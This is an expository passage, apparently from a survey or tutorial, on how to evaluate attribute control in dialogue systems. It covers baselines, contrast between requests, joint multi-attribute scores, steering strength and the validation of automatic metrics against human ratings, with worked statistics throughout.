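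The judges agreed much better on differences in scores. Both gave higher adaptation scores when the booking model received the customer's trait, and their estimates of the improvement correlated at 0.92 across the ten traits. As with attribute classifiers, an evaluator should therefore compare two systems' scores only if they come from the same judge.

Changing the prompt can matter too. Li and colleagues found that single-score judges' ability to pick the right reply changed noticeably when the scale went from five points to seven. An evaluator who keeps the human-labelled replies from the first check can, with little extra work, test a new judge or prompt on them before relying on its scores.

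## Presence of an attribute and control over it

An attribute such as happiness is either present in a single reply or absent from it. A system controls the attribute to the extent that its replies change in the requested way when the request changes. The metrics described so far measure presence, and their average over a test set can be high even for a system whose replies don't depend on the request.

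### Gain over an uncontrolled baseline

In the DailyDialog experiments by Zeng and colleagues, unmodified DialoGPT had an emotion accuracy of 50.36% although it never received a request. The requests were labels taken from human replies to the same contexts, so an ordinary reply often met them by chance. DCG, the best controlled system, reached 70.66%, so its gain over unmodified DialoGPT is about 20 points, not 70. In general,

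$$\text{gain} = P(\text{reply shows } a \mid a \text{ requested}) - P(\text{reply shows } a \mid \text{no request}),$$

where $a$ is the attribute value and both probabilities refer to the same contexts. Classifier errors usually shrink the gain, as they do any difference between two systems' scores.

The size of the gain depends on the baseline. Two other systems in the same experiments also received no request but did learn from DailyDialog's replies.

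| Baseline without a request | Emotion accuracy | DCG's gain | Speech-act accuracy | DCG's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DialoGPT, unmodified | 50.36 | 20.30 | 27.82 | 11.16 |
| Prompt tuning | 57.06 | 13.60 | 30.36 | 8.62 |
| Fine-tuning | 62.74 | 7.92 | 35.66 | 3.32 |

Part of the 20 points therefore comes from learning how people in DailyDialog talk. Prompt tuning is the closest comparison for DCG because it is DCG without the part that receives the request. The difference between the two puts the effect of the request at about 14 points for emotion and 9 for speech act. The fine-tuned model is a tougher comparison because training changed all of its parameters, and DCG beats it by only 3 points on speech acts.

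The fine-tuned model is the natural baseline for CTRL because the two differ only in whether they received the request. CTRL's gain over this baseline is 4.6 points for emotion and −2.2 points for speech act. Telling the model which speech act to use made it slightly less likely to use it, which cannot be seen from its accuracy of 33.50% alone.

Leaving the request out may not give a fair baseline either, because adding any text to a prompt can alter the output. *Beyond Prompt Adherence* (2026) examines three speech generators that take a written description of the desired voice. A plain request for a lower pitch worked in all three, but neutral and nonsense descriptions also shifted several measurements in some of them. For a dialogue model, a better baseline might be an instruction of similar length that mentions no attribute, such as "Reply to this message in a natural way."

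### Replies under opposite requests

A more direct test gives the system the same context with two different requests and compares the replies:

$$\text{contrast} = P(\text{reply shows } a \mid a \text{ requested}) - P(\text{reply shows } a \mid b \text{ requested})$$

Suppose two systems each reply to 100 messages, once with a request for happiness and once with a request for sadness.

| | Happy replies when asked for happiness | Happy replies when asked for sadness | Contrast |
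|---|---|---|---|
| System X | 95 | 90 | 5 |
| System Y | 80 | 10 | 70 |

System X would rank first in a test where every request was for happiness, even though it writes almost the same replies whatever the request. Zeng and colleagues tried only one request per context, so their results can't show whether a system's replies to the same context change with the request.

Lorandi and Belz requested every value of the attribute for each prompt, so their accuracy reflects the contrast. When the attribute has two values and the classifier always picks one of them, accuracy averaged over both requests equals $(1 + \text{contrast})/2$. PPLM's average sentiment score of 73.8% therefore corresponds to a contrast of about 48 points, and DExperts' 50.4% to less than one point.

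When an attribute has more than two values, evaluators can also check whether a request affects only the value it names. *Neuron-Level Emotion Control in Speech-Generative Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) subtracts the average effect on the other emotions from the effect on the requested one, both relative to the unmodified model. At the weakest setting, scores from one automatic scorer rose by 0.78 points for the requested emotion and by an average of 0.48 for the others, a difference of 0.30. More than half of the apparent success was a general rise in emotion.

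It isn't always reasonable to request opposite values of an attribute for the same context. A sad reply to "I finally passed my driving test" would be rude or baffling, and a good model might not produce one even when asked. Contexts that allow either value, such as "I start my new job on Monday", give a fairer test of control, but the score then applies only to such contexts.

### Several attributes in one reply

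When a reply is required both to express happiness and to ask a question, it fails if it does only one. But papers tend to report a separate score for each attribute, or the average of the two. Lorandi and Belz argue that the average is misleading, and also count how often a text has both the requested sentiment and the requested topic. The last column, calculated from their figures, shows the joint score expected if success on one attribute were independent of success on the other.

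| System | Sentiment | Topic | Average | Both | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior CTG | 85.5 | 64.9 | 75.2 | 53.9 | 55.5 |
| PPLM | 59.7 | 86.6 | 73.2 | 51.9 | 51.7 |
| Llama 2, no examples in prompt | 87.6 | 55.7 | 71.6 | 48.4 | 48.8 |
| Falcon, no examples in prompt | 67.9 | 40.7 | 54.3 | 29.3 | 27.6 |
| Multi CTG | 50.1 | 24.9 | 37.5 | 12.5 | 12.5 |

Only 53.9% of Prior CTG's texts met the whole request, although its average of 75.2 suggests that three in four did. The average is even more misleading for Multi CTG. Its 37.5 is about half of Prior CTG's average, but only 12.5% of its texts met the whole request. With two sentiments and four topics, a system that ignored the request would meet it equally often.

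The paper's text describes PPLM as the best system on both the average and the joint score, but in its table Prior CTG scores two points higher on each. PPLM's figures also need some caution, because its topic score of 86.6 probably reflects only one topic. In the list that matches the study's four topics to each system's own, PPLM has an equivalent only for science and technology, which was the easiest topic for every system.

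All the joint scores are within two points of the product of the two separate scores, so there is little sign that meeting one part of a request made these systems fail on the other. The separate scores alone can't show this. With scores of 85.5 and 64.9, the joint score could be anywhere from 50.4, if the failures never coincided, to 64.9, if every text with the right topic also had the right sentiment. DCG scored 70.66% on emotion and 38.98% on speech act, so its joint score could be anywhere from 10% to 39%. Zeng and colleagues don't report it, although their paper is about combinations of attributes.

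Adding a second attribute to the request lowered Prior CTG's scores much more than Llama 2's. By the same majority vote of three classifiers, Prior CTG scored 92.4 for sentiment and 82.7 for topic when each was requested alone, but 85.5 and 64.9 when both were requested together. Llama 2's scores fell only from 89.1 to 87.6 for sentiment and from 56.0 to 55.7 for topic. Prior CTG's lead on topic therefore shrank from 26.7 points to 9.2.

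Some work still averages scores across attributes. *Steering Without Breaking* (2026) controls sentiment, topic and formality in language models that fill in a text in several passes rather than word by word. For requests with several attributes, it tries twenty strengths and picks the one with the highest mean classifier confidence among those that keep the text reasonably fluent. A mean can favour text that scores high on one attribute and low on another. Confidences of 0.99 and 0.37 average 0.68 and would beat 0.65 and 0.65, although the second pair is more likely to satisfy a user who wants both attributes.

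Joint scores also become stricter as a request includes more attributes. If five independent attributes are each present in 90% of replies, only 59% of replies would have all five. Requiring every attribute in each reply suits a list of instructions but not a persona.

### Combinations absent from training

A system may learn to express surprise and to ask questions without being trained on any surprised questions. Zeng and colleagues tested this by keeping some combinations of emotion and speech act out of training. CTRL's emotion accuracy was 71.27% on combinations from training and 67.34% on new ones. Its speech-act accuracy fell much further, from 43.15% to 33.50%. DCG's emotion and speech-act accuracy fell by only 0.41 and 0.11 points, respectively.

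Those losses imply that DCG scored about 71.1% and 39.1% on the familiar combinations, slightly below CTRL on emotion and four points below on speech act. An evaluation without new combinations would have ranked CTRL first. DCG's advantage is that it does about as well on new combinations as on familiar ones, probably because it turns every request into vectors with one shared network and learns to tell the right combination from altered ones.

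Accuracy may fall on new combinations because they are harder to express or classify, even if the model hasn't lost control. The fine-tuned model, which received no requests, also did worse on them. A fairer test of control is how much requests raise accuracy above that model's, and CTRL still shows a loss by this measure. Its speech-act accuracy was higher than the fine-tuned model's on familiar combinations but two points lower on new ones.

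Zeng and colleagues trained PPLM's steering classifier on the test data as well as the training data, because it can't handle attribute combinations it wasn't trained on. PPLM's results therefore don't belong in this comparison.

CatPrompt places separately trained vectors for emotion and speech act side by side, but this fails to combine the two attributes. In Zeng and colleagues' plot of the vectors for all 24 combinations, the points nearly collapsed into four, one for each speech act. The model was attending to whichever attribute came last and could barely distinguish the emotions. The accuracies are consistent with this, as CatPrompt improved on prompt tuning by 6.4 points for speech act but only 3.9 for emotion.

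### Requested strength

People often want an attribute only to a certain degree. If someone asks for a slightly warmer reply and gets an effusive one, the system has failed, but most presence scores would still be high. *Beyond Linear Steering* (2025), for example, has GPT-4o-mini rate target attributes from 0 (absent) to 10 (unquestionably present), a scale with no score for an attribute that is too strong.

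Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, treat strength as a distance. They have language models rewrite texts, and they place each text in a space with one axis per attribute, scaled from 0 to 1. Let $\mathbf{z}_0$ be the original text's position, $\mathbf{z}^*$ the requested position and $\hat{\mathbf{z}}$ the position of the rewrite. The steering error is the distance $\lVert \mathbf{z}^* - \hat{\mathbf{z}} \rVert$. It has two parts:

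- miscalibration, the error along the requested direction, divided by the length of the requested move;
- orthogonality, the error at right angles to that direction, divided by the length of the actual move.

In dialogue, a system's uncontrolled reply could serve as the original text. Suppose that reply scores 0.3 for happiness and 0.5 for formality, and the request is to raise happiness to 0.7 and leave formality unchanged. The new reply scores 0.9 for happiness and 0.8 for formality. Happiness overshoots its target by 0.2 on a requested move of 0.4, so miscalibration is $0.2/0.4 = 0.5$. Formality rises by 0.3, and the actual move has length $\sqrt{0.6^2 + 0.3^2} \approx 0.67$, so orthogonality is $0.3/0.67 \approx 0.45$. The total error is $\sqrt{0.2^2 + 0.3^2} \approx 0.36$. The rise in happiness from 0.3 to 0.9 would not by itself show the overshoot or the change in formality.

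Chang and colleagues tested how well language models control attributes, using 64 texts with 32 requests each. They measured reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length with simple formulas, so classifier errors played no part. The best Llama model had a median steering error of 0.45, compared with 0.77 for random positions. Its median orthogonality was 0.72, so a large part of the typical change was unrequested. Larger models came closer to the requested amount of change but had nearly as many side effects.

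Some attributes tended to change together. For example, when asked only to make a text harder to read, the models also made it more formal. The median error was 0.40 for requests that followed this tendency and 0.54 for requests that went against it, such as "harder to read and less formal". The models all date from 2025 or earlier, so the error levels may be outdated, but the method applies to any model.

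Miscalibration and orthogonality, which measures side effects, have to be reported together because a system can avoid side effects by doing nothing. Before further training, a small Llama model copied the original text unchanged in 13% of cases. When Chang and colleagues rewarded the model only for low orthogonality, its orthogonality fell from 0.15 to 0.03, but its miscalibration rose from 0.99 to 1.46, which is worse than the score of 1 for leaving every text unchanged. Rewarding it for low overall steering error instead cut miscalibration to 0.29 and left orthogonality almost the same as before training, at 0.16.

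Another way to measure strength is to request several levels and check whether the judged strength rises with them. *From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation* (2026) requests one to three attributes at a time, each at one of seven levels, has a judge model rate the result on the same scale, and fits a line to requested and judged strength. The paper's steering method had a steeper slope than a numeric instruction in the prompt on 29 of 35 dimensions. A steeper slope is usually better, because a low slope means that strength varies less than requested. For example, if requests from 1 to 7 produce judged strengths from only 3 to 5, the slope is 1/3. But a slope above 1 means that the system exaggerates, and a system whose replies were always two levels too strong would still have a slope of 1. The average gap between requested and judged strength would reveal both faults.

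Rank correlation can also be high when control is coarse. In *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?*, Tabach (2026) gave Claude Haiku instructions containing one of ten words, from "slightly" to "drastically", and had it choose how much of a resource to allocate. The Spearman correlation between word and amount was 0.845, even though the ten words produced only five different median amounts and the four weaker words all produced the same one. Near the limits of what was possible, most strong words led the model to make no change. The study tested numerical allocations rather than dialogue, but requests for a "slightly" or "somewhat" happier reply could have the same problem.

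Steering too strongly can also ruin the output. In *Neuron-Level Emotion Control in Speech-Generative Large Audio-Language Models*, the strongest setting raised the match with the requested emotion by 9 or 21 points, depending on the scorer, but it also raised the word error rate of the speech from 19% to 204%. The rate can exceed 100% because extra words count as errors. The score for how natural the speech sounded fell only from 4.00 to 3.91, so a separate quality score can fail to reflect the damage if it measures a different aspect of quality.

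*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) therefore checks language quality, general abilities and safety at every steering strength, and reports each as a change from the unsteered model on the same prompts. This applies the same gain formula to properties that a request should not change.

### Control and the quality of a conversation

A system can follow a request perfectly and still be tiresome to talk to. *What makes a good conversation?* (See et al., 2019) provides the best evidence on this difference between control and quality. It tested 28 configurations of a chatbot trained on Persona-Chat, varying four attributes: repetition, specificity (the use of rare words), relatedness to the partner's last message, and question-asking. More than 100 crowdworkers chatted with each configuration for six turns, then rated the whole conversation on eight qualities, including how engaging it was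 and how well the chatbot listened.

See and colleagues set the target for a whole dialogue rather than a single reply. For questions, they trained the model with a setting from 0 to 10 that represented the share of utterances containing a question mark, so 7 meant 70%. The table compares the requested share with the share the model produced on a separate set of dialogues, and gives average ratings on a scale of 1 to 4.

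| Questions requested | Questions produced | Engaging | Listening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0% | 2.92 | 3.29 |
| 10% | 17.3% | 2.94 | 3.32 |
| 40% | 48.9% | 2.88 | 3.37 |
| 70% | 65.7% | 3.07 | 3.23 |
| 100% | 79.7% | 2.90 | 3.12 |
| 100%, adjusted | 99.5% | 2.84 | 3.18 |

The last row had the best control but the lowest rating for engagingness. See and colleagues conclude that asking questions about 66% of the time is most engaging, whereas people in the dataset asked questions in only 29% of their utterances. With around 100 raters per row, differences of less than about 0.25 could be due to chance, so the exact rate that is most engaging is uncertain.

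The adjustment in the last row was necessary because two controls conflicted. To stop the chatbot from repeating itself, See and colleagues penalised word pairs it had already used. This also discouraged "do you" and "what is", which many questions contain. Raising specificity from its lowest to its highest setting also reduced the share of utterances with a question from 49% to 9%, so raters who compared those chatbots were reacting to the difference in questions as well as to rare words.

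The results for relatedness are much clearer. Here the control method gave extra weight to words whose vectors were similar to that of the partner's last message.

| Weight on relatedness | Similarity to last message | Engaging | Makes sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | −0.09 | 2.48 | 3.14 |
| 0 | 0.14 | 3.01 | 3.73 |
| 5 | 0.44 | 2.88 | 3.49 |
| 10 | 0.67 | 2.39 | 3.16 |
| 13 | 0.73 | 2.10 | 2.70 |

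Each increase in the weight raised similarity, so the control worked as designed, but every rating fell at weights above 0. Asked about getting coffee, a chatbot with a high weight answered, "Not often, usually with drinks, espresso, latte, tea, etc." If the request was for maximum relatedness, a control metric should score this answer highly, but a quality metric should not.

Control and quality can also improve together. Reducing one chatbot's repetition of its own earlier word pairs from 47% to under 1% raised its engagingness score from 2.35 to 2.95. The chatbot was a small neural network that repeated itself constantly. Current language models seldom repeat themselves that much, so the benefit is specific to models of that period.

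### Why MAUDE and FlowEval don't measure control

Two reference-free metrics were later tested on these conversations, but neither measures control. In *Learning an Unreferenced Metric for Online Dialogue Evaluation*, Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2020) trained their metric MAUDE to tell the real next utterance in a Persona-Chat conversation from false ones, such as random utterances or the real one with its words shuffled. MAUDE takes only the context and the reply as input, so it gives a reply the same score whether the request was for many questions or for none.

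Sinha and colleagues averaged MAUDE's scores over each conversation and compared them with the crowdworkers' ratings. The Spearman correlation was 0.73 for inquisitiveness, 0.23 for engagingness and −0.04 for avoiding repetition. The correlation for inquisitiveness suggests that MAUDE gives higher scores to chatbots that ask about the other person. But a chatbot that constantly asked questions after being told to ask none would also get a high score, and a metric of control should give it a low one.

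*FlowEval* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2022) assigns a speech act to each sentence of a dialogue, finds human conversations with a similar sequence of acts or similar content, and scores the dialogue by its resemblance to the closest one. Zhao and colleagues used 278 of the conversations, from three of the chatbots, and collected new ratings of their overall quality. On the test portion, FlowEval's scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.30 with these ratings. FlowEval does not take the request as input either. Because it compares dialogues with typical human conversation, a chatbot that followed an instruction to ask a question on every turn would probably score lower for doing so.

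FlowEval's first step could still help measure control. Its classifier labels sentences as questions, statements, greetings and so on, with 90% accuracy on new text. An evaluator could use these labels to compare the share of questions in a conversation with the share requested, as in the table of question settings, and use a separate metric for the conversation's quality.

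## Agreement with human ratings

Papers that introduce a metric usually report its correlation with human ratings, and later papers then use the metric instead of collecting ratings. Going from correlation to replacement in this way relies on four premises:

1. The ratings are reliable.
2. The comparison between metrics is fair.
3. The sample is large enough.
4. The correlation describes the level, single replies or whole systems, at which people will use the metric.

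Zeng and colleagues report that MAE has a Pearson correlation of 0.58 with human ratings for persona. This result is a useful test case because each premise affects how to interpret it.

### Reliability of the ratings

Raters who disagree at random add noise to the average rating, and no metric can predict noise. Classical test theory splits each rating into a true score, which is the average that an unlimited pool of similar raters would give the reply, and a random error. The reliability $R$ of the ratings is the share of their variance that comes from true scores. The attenuation formula gives the correlation to expect between a metric and the ratings:

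$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{R_{\text{metric}} \times R_{\text{ratings}}}$$

Here $r_{\text{true}}$ is the correlation without random error. A metric that always gives the same reply the same score has $R_{\text{metric}} = 1$, so even a perfect metric can be expected to reach a correlation of at most $\sqrt{R_{\text{ratings}}}$.

Averaging over more raters reduces the noise. If one rater has reliability $R_1$, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of $k$ raters:

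$$R_k = \frac{k R_1}{1 + (k-1) R_1}$$

With $R_1 = 0.6$ and five raters, this is $3/3.4 \approx 0.88$, which caps the correlation near $\sqrt{0.88} \approx 0.94$. The table shows the cap for this case and for two measured reliabilities. *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026) collected ratings of how safe places look in images, and *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026) used ratings of language learners' spoken fluency.

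| | Reliability of one rater | Cap with 1 rater | 3 raters | 5 raters | 20 raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived safety | 0.14 | 0.37 | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| Fluency of speech | 0.37 | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.96 |
| Example in the text | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.98 |

The reliability of ratings of generated text can fall between the values in the last two rows. *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026) reports a reliability of 0.49 to 0.55 for individual ratings.

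Zeng and colleagues report rater agreement of 0.58 for persona but do not name the coefficient. If 0.58 is the reliability of a single rater, the highest correlation a metric could reach with the five-rater average is 0.93, and MAE's correlation with the true scores would be about $0.58/0.93 = 0.62$. If it is already the reliability of the five-rater average, that maximum is only 0.76, and MAE's correlation with the true scores would be about 0.76. In either case, MAE misses a good deal of what the raters saw.

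These formulas assume that raters are interchangeable and equally noisy on every reply. They also assume that the raters' errors are independent of one another, of the true scores and of the metric's errors. Independence fails if all the raters share a habit, such as giving extra credit for "wow". The habit then becomes part of the true score, so it raises reliability without making the ratings more valid. A metric that also rewards "wow" will correlate well with these ratings.

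Equal noise is also unlikely, since most people would agree about "Wow, congratulations! When was it?" but might be split on whether "I was out on the ice all morning" expresses a love of skating. Cumlin (2026), in *Rho-Perfect*, estimates the cap without this assumption:

$$\text{cap} = \sqrt{1 - \frac{\text{average squared standard error of the replies' mean ratings}}{\text{variance of the replies' mean ratings}}}$$

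The standard errors are calculated from each reply's own ratings, so replies can differ in both their noise and their number of ratings. Cumlin recommends at least 50 items with at least three ratings each. This cap can be tested, because its square should equal the correlation between the average ratings of two separate groups of raters. For 60 songs that people had rated for emotional intensity, the squared cap estimated from half the raters was 0.50, matching the actual correlation between the halves. The songs averaged 57 ratings each, so each half had nearly 30 per song, but the cap was still only about 0.71.

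A cap can also fall because the items are too similar. In Cumlin's test of a model that predicts the sound quality of speech, the cap fell from 0.95 over all the recordings to 0.82 over the clean ones, and the model's correlation fell from 0.87 to 0.62. Replies from a strong current language model could cause the same problem. If nearly all of them express the requested emotion, a metric has little true variation to predict.

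### Agreement between people is not the ceiling

Researchers often treat the agreement between two human raters as the highest score a metric could reach. Uto (2026), in *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?*, shows that this sets the bar too low, and derives a separate target for a scorer that is as noisy as one human rater. With $R_1 = 0.6$ and an average of five raters, the three standards are:

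- 0.60 for the correlation between two individual raters;
- $\sqrt{0.6 \times 0.88} \approx 0.73$ for one additional rater against the average of the five;
- 0.94 for a perfect metric against the same average.

A metric that correlates at only 0.7 with the true scores would reach $0.7 \times 0.94 \approx 0.66$. It would seem to agree with people better than they agree with each other, although it accounts for only half of the variance in the true scores and does worse than one additional rater. The gap between the standards widens as ratings get noisier. For fluency of speech, the average of 80 raters had a cap of 0.99, but a single rater would be expected to reach only 0.60 against that average.

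This helps to explain a finding by Elangovan, Xu and colleagues in *Beyond correlation* (2024). They had Claude 3 Sonnet label sentence pairs from an entailment dataset with five human labels per pair. The table compares Krippendorff's alpha among the human labellers with alpha between the model and the human majority label. The last column shows the percentage of pairs on which the model matched the majority label.

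| Pairs | Share of data | People with people | Model with majority | Matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 0.70 | 0.72 | 82% |
| All five people agree | 58% | 1.00 | 0.83 | 89% |
| Four of five agree | 25% | 0.39 | 0.66 | 78% |
| Fewer agree | 16% | 0.04 | 0.37 | 61% |

The model falls well behind a person on the pairs that people find clear. Elangovan and colleagues therefore conclude that it looks as good as a person over the whole dataset largely because the labels are noisy.

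The comparison in the second row is somewhat biased against the model. Human agreement is perfect there because Elangovan and colleagues selected pairs that all five people had labelled the same way, and a sixth person would probably disagree with some of those labels too. The last column is more informative. The model's answer differed from the unanimous label on 11% of these pairs, and ambiguity is a poor explanation for most of those errors. Anyone validating an attribute metric could report its results separately for replies on which the raters agreed and replies on which they were divided.

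### The handicap of a yes-or-no score

Right-or-wrong classifier labels are at a disadvantage against graded scores, and this alone can decide which of two metrics has the higher correlation.

Suppose the human ratings follow a normal distribution, rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The best possible yes-or-no score then says "yes" to every reply above some threshold $t$. Let $p$ be the share of replies above it. The covariance between the rating $Z$ and this score $B$ is the average of $Z \times B$, which for a normal distribution equals the height $\varphi(t)$ of the bell curve at the threshold. The standard deviation of $B$ is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so the correlation is

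$$r_{\max} = \frac{\varphi(t)}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}$$

This is $0.399/0.5 \approx 0.80$ for an even split and $0.175/0.3 \approx 0.58$ for a 90/10 split. A classifier that made no mistakes would therefore get a correlation of 0.58 if 90% of the replies met the request, which is no better than MAE's correlation for persona.

Zeng and colleagues compare MAE, which is a probability, with classifier scores whose form they don't specify, though the name "accuracy" suggests right-or-wrong labels. If the human ratings are normally distributed, converting MAE's emotion score to yes or no, with about the same share of "yes" answers as the classifier, would lower its Pearson correlation with the ratings from 0.68 to about 0.53. The classifier's correlation was 0.52, so yes-or-no scoring could account for all of MAE's lead on emotion.

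The classifier's handicap may have been smaller, though. Its Spearman and Kendall coefficients are nearly equal for both emotion (0.49 and 0.48) and speech acts (0.41 and 0.40). The two coefficients are equal when the score and the ratings each have only two values. The near-match supports the view that the classifier's scores were labels, but it also suggests that most ratings took just a few values. A yes-or-no score is at less of a disadvantage with such ratings, and could reach a correlation of 1 if the ratings had only two values. Zeng and colleagues could settle this with their data by using the classifier's probability for the requested label as its score, or by converting MAE's scores to yes or no as well.

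Coarse scores also reduce judge models' correlation with human ratings somewhat. Elangovan and colleagues had Claude 3 Sonnet rate the relevance of each summary in a set twenty times. On the summaries that all three human raters had scored identically, the median of the model's twenty ratings had a Spearman correlation of 0.49 with the human scores, while the mean, a less coarse score, had a correlation of 0.60.

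### Sample size and shared contexts

A correlation from a sample is only an estimate. Fisher's transformation gives an approximate 95% interval:

$$z = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}, \qquad \text{standard error of } z = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n-3}}$$

For $r = 0.58$ and 100 independent replies, $z$ is 0.66 and its standard error is 0.10. The interval for $z$ runs from 0.46 to 0.86, which corresponds to correlations from 0.43 to 0.70. Narrowing the interval for the correlation to about 0.05 on either side would take nearly 700 replies.

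Replies to the same context are not independent. Zeng and colleagues collected replies from three systems to each of at most 100 contexts. If the context is "I finally passed my driving test" and the requested emotion is happiness, all three systems will probably succeed, and both the metric and the raters will probably score all three replies highly. The second and third replies add less information than replies to new contexts would. As a rough guide, if the relevant quantities have a correlation of 0.5 within a context, 300 replies carry about as much information as $300/(1 + 2 \times 0.5) = 150$ independent ones. The interval around 0.58 would then be 0.46 to 0.68, instead of 0.50 to 0.65 for 300 independent replies.

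It is also wrong to compare two metrics by checking whether their intervals overlap. Both metrics score the same replies, so an unusual sample tends to affect both correlations in similar ways. A paired bootstrap takes this into account:

1. Draw contexts at random with replacement until there are as many as in the original sample, and keep all the replies to each.
2. Calculate both metrics' correlations with the ratings on this sample, and subtract one from the other.
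3. Repeat this several thousand times.
4. Take the middle 95% of the differences. If they are all above zero, the first metric's lead is unlikely to be due to chance.

For persona, MAE's Pearson correlation with human ratings was 0.58 and CTRLEval's was 0.41. Because both metrics scored the same replies, the strength of the evidence for a real difference depends on how strongly the metrics correlate with each other. With 100 independent replies, Williams's test, a standard test for comparing two correlations with the same ratings, gives a p-value of about 0.10 if the metrics correlate at 0.2 and about 0.01 if they correlate at 0.7. Zeng and colleagues report neither the correlation between the metrics nor a test of the difference, so the size of MAE's lead alone can't show whether it is reliable.

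*The illusion of a perfect metric* (2025) finds that researchers validate metrics with different tasks, coefficients, significance tests and amounts of human data, which makes the published correlations hard to compare. It also cites a 2021 study that found wide confidence intervals for summary-quality metrics.

### Single replies, whole systems and pooled data

A developer needs a metric that works on single replies to pick the best of five candidates, but needs only accurate averages to compare finished systems. A high correlation with human ratings at one level is weak evidence of a high correlation at the other.

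The best-known example in dialogue is ADEM, a neural network that Lowe, Noseworthy and colleagues (2017) trained in *Towards an Automatic Turing Test* to predict people's ratings of Twitter replies from the context, the reply and a reference answer. At the system level, its Pearson correlation with the ratings was 0.954, compared with 0.31 for BLEU-2. But the system-level comparison included only four "systems", one of which was people writing replies. Fisher's confidence interval for ADEM's correlation, which is very rough for so few points, runs from about −0.1 to almost 1. On single replies, ADEM's correlation was 0.44.

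Lowe and colleagues then tested whether ADEM works on systems that were not in its training data. They left out one source of replies at a time, retrained ADEM on the other three, and measured its correlation on all test replies and on those from the missing source.

| Source left out of training | All test replies | Replies from that source |
|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF, a word-matching search | 0.41 | 0.20 |
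| Dual Encoder, a neural search | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| HRED, a neural text generator | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| People | 0.30 | 0.15 |

Lowe and colleagues conclude that ADEM generalises to every source except the Dual Encoder. That conclusion is generous, since the correlations for the other three sources are at most 0.20. With around 150 replies per source, each correlation also has a margin of error of about ±0.16.

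Unfamiliar replies could explain the low figures in the last column, and so could the fact that each figure covers only one source. People rated human and HRED replies higher than those from the two search systems, so a metric that only detected which source a reply came from would correlate positively with their ratings across all four sources, but not within a single source.

Pooling different attributes can have the same effect. In this invented example, a system handles requests for happiness well and requests for fear badly.

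| | Reply 1 | Reply 2 | Reply 3 | Reply 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fear requested: human rating | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Fear requested: metric | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Happiness requested: human rating | 4 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Happiness requested: metric | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The correlation is 0.94 over all eight replies but exactly 0 within each emotion, so the metric is useless for choosing between two frightened replies. Almost all of its apparent success comes from the difference between requests.

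Zeng and colleagues calculate a separate correlation for each attribute but pool the replies from all three systems. For speech acts, the systems' average human ratings were 2.05, 2.30 and 2.85. If individual ratings had a standard deviation between 0.7 and 0.9, a score that identified only which system wrote each reply would have a correlation of 0.37 to 0.48 with them. MAE's correlation was 0.54. The pooled figure is therefore not enough to tell whether MAE distinguishes good replies from bad ones within each system, though it may well do so. Reporting one correlation per system, as the CTRLEval study did, would show whether it does.

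### What the raters were asked

The wording of a question affects how reliable people's ratings are. Lowe and colleagues found that people agreed fairly well on a reply's overall quality (a median kappa of 0.63) and on whether it was on topic (0.57), but kappa was only 0.12 for how specific a reply was to its context. When they asked how common the reply was instead, and gave clearer examples, kappa rose to 0.31. A metric for specificity would have looked worse with the first question because the ratings were less reliable.

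Raters may also not have judged topic and overall quality separately, since their scores for the two correlated at 0.72. Similarly, if the same people rate a reply's happiness and its quality, they may score a pleasant, fluent reply as happier than it is. Having different people rate each would prevent this.

Attribute ratings also depend on whether the raters know which attribute was requested. Zeng and colleagues asked raters how well a reply matched the expected attribute, so the raters must have known what it was. A rater looking for happiness in "That is good to know" will find it more easily than one who has to name the emotion unprompted. This could partly explain why their raters recognised the requested speech act so much more often than the classifier did.

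For category labels, raters can choose from the full list without seeing which label was requested, and a program can check whether the two match. This doesn't work for persona sentences, because nobody can choose from an unlimited list. Instead, evaluators could show raters either the requested persona sentence or a different one, without saying which. How often raters accept the wrong sentences would show how lenient they are.

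### Genuine disagreement about emotion and style

The attenuation formula treats all disagreement between raters as error. For emotion and style, some disagreement reflects real differences in how people read a reply. "Well, look who finally passed" may sound affectionate to one person and sarcastic to another.

Averaging the ratings hides disagreement between raters. On a scale from 1 to 3, a reply that everyone rates 2 has the same average as one that half the raters give a 1 and the other half a 3. A metric that predicts 2 for both will look accurate, although nobody gave the second reply a 2. Elangovan and colleagues suggest grouping items by their median human rating and measuring, within each group, how much the distribution of a judge model's ratings differs from the distribution of human ratings. They acknowledge that this can miss serious errors on individual items, so they recommend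 it as a supplement to correlations.

When groups of people read replies differently, a metric that matches the average rating may match only the majority's view. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) simulated a larger and a smaller group of annotators who disagreed about the right answer. A simulated language model that followed the larger group usually passed the test of whether it could stand in for a human annotator, while one that followed the smaller group rarely passed when the larger group dominated the pool. Omar, Dror and colleagues suggest running the test separately for each group if every group's view matters. They also offer a variant in which a model fails if it makes the ratings more uniform than people's own.

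### Tests for replacing a rater

No fixed level of correlation justifies replacing human raters, because the highest achievable correlation depends on the task. Two recent tests use a more practical criterion, which is whether a language model would serve as well as one more human annotator.

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, need at least three annotators and recommend 50 to 100 items. For emotion labels, their test would work like this:

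1. Set one annotator aside.
2. For each reply, check whether the model or that annotator agrees better with the remaining annotators. A tie counts for both.
3. Compare the share of replies on which the model did at least as well with the share on which the annotator did. The model wins if its share is higher, or lower by significantly less than a fixed allowance.
4. Repeat this for every annotator. The model passes if it wins against at least half of them.

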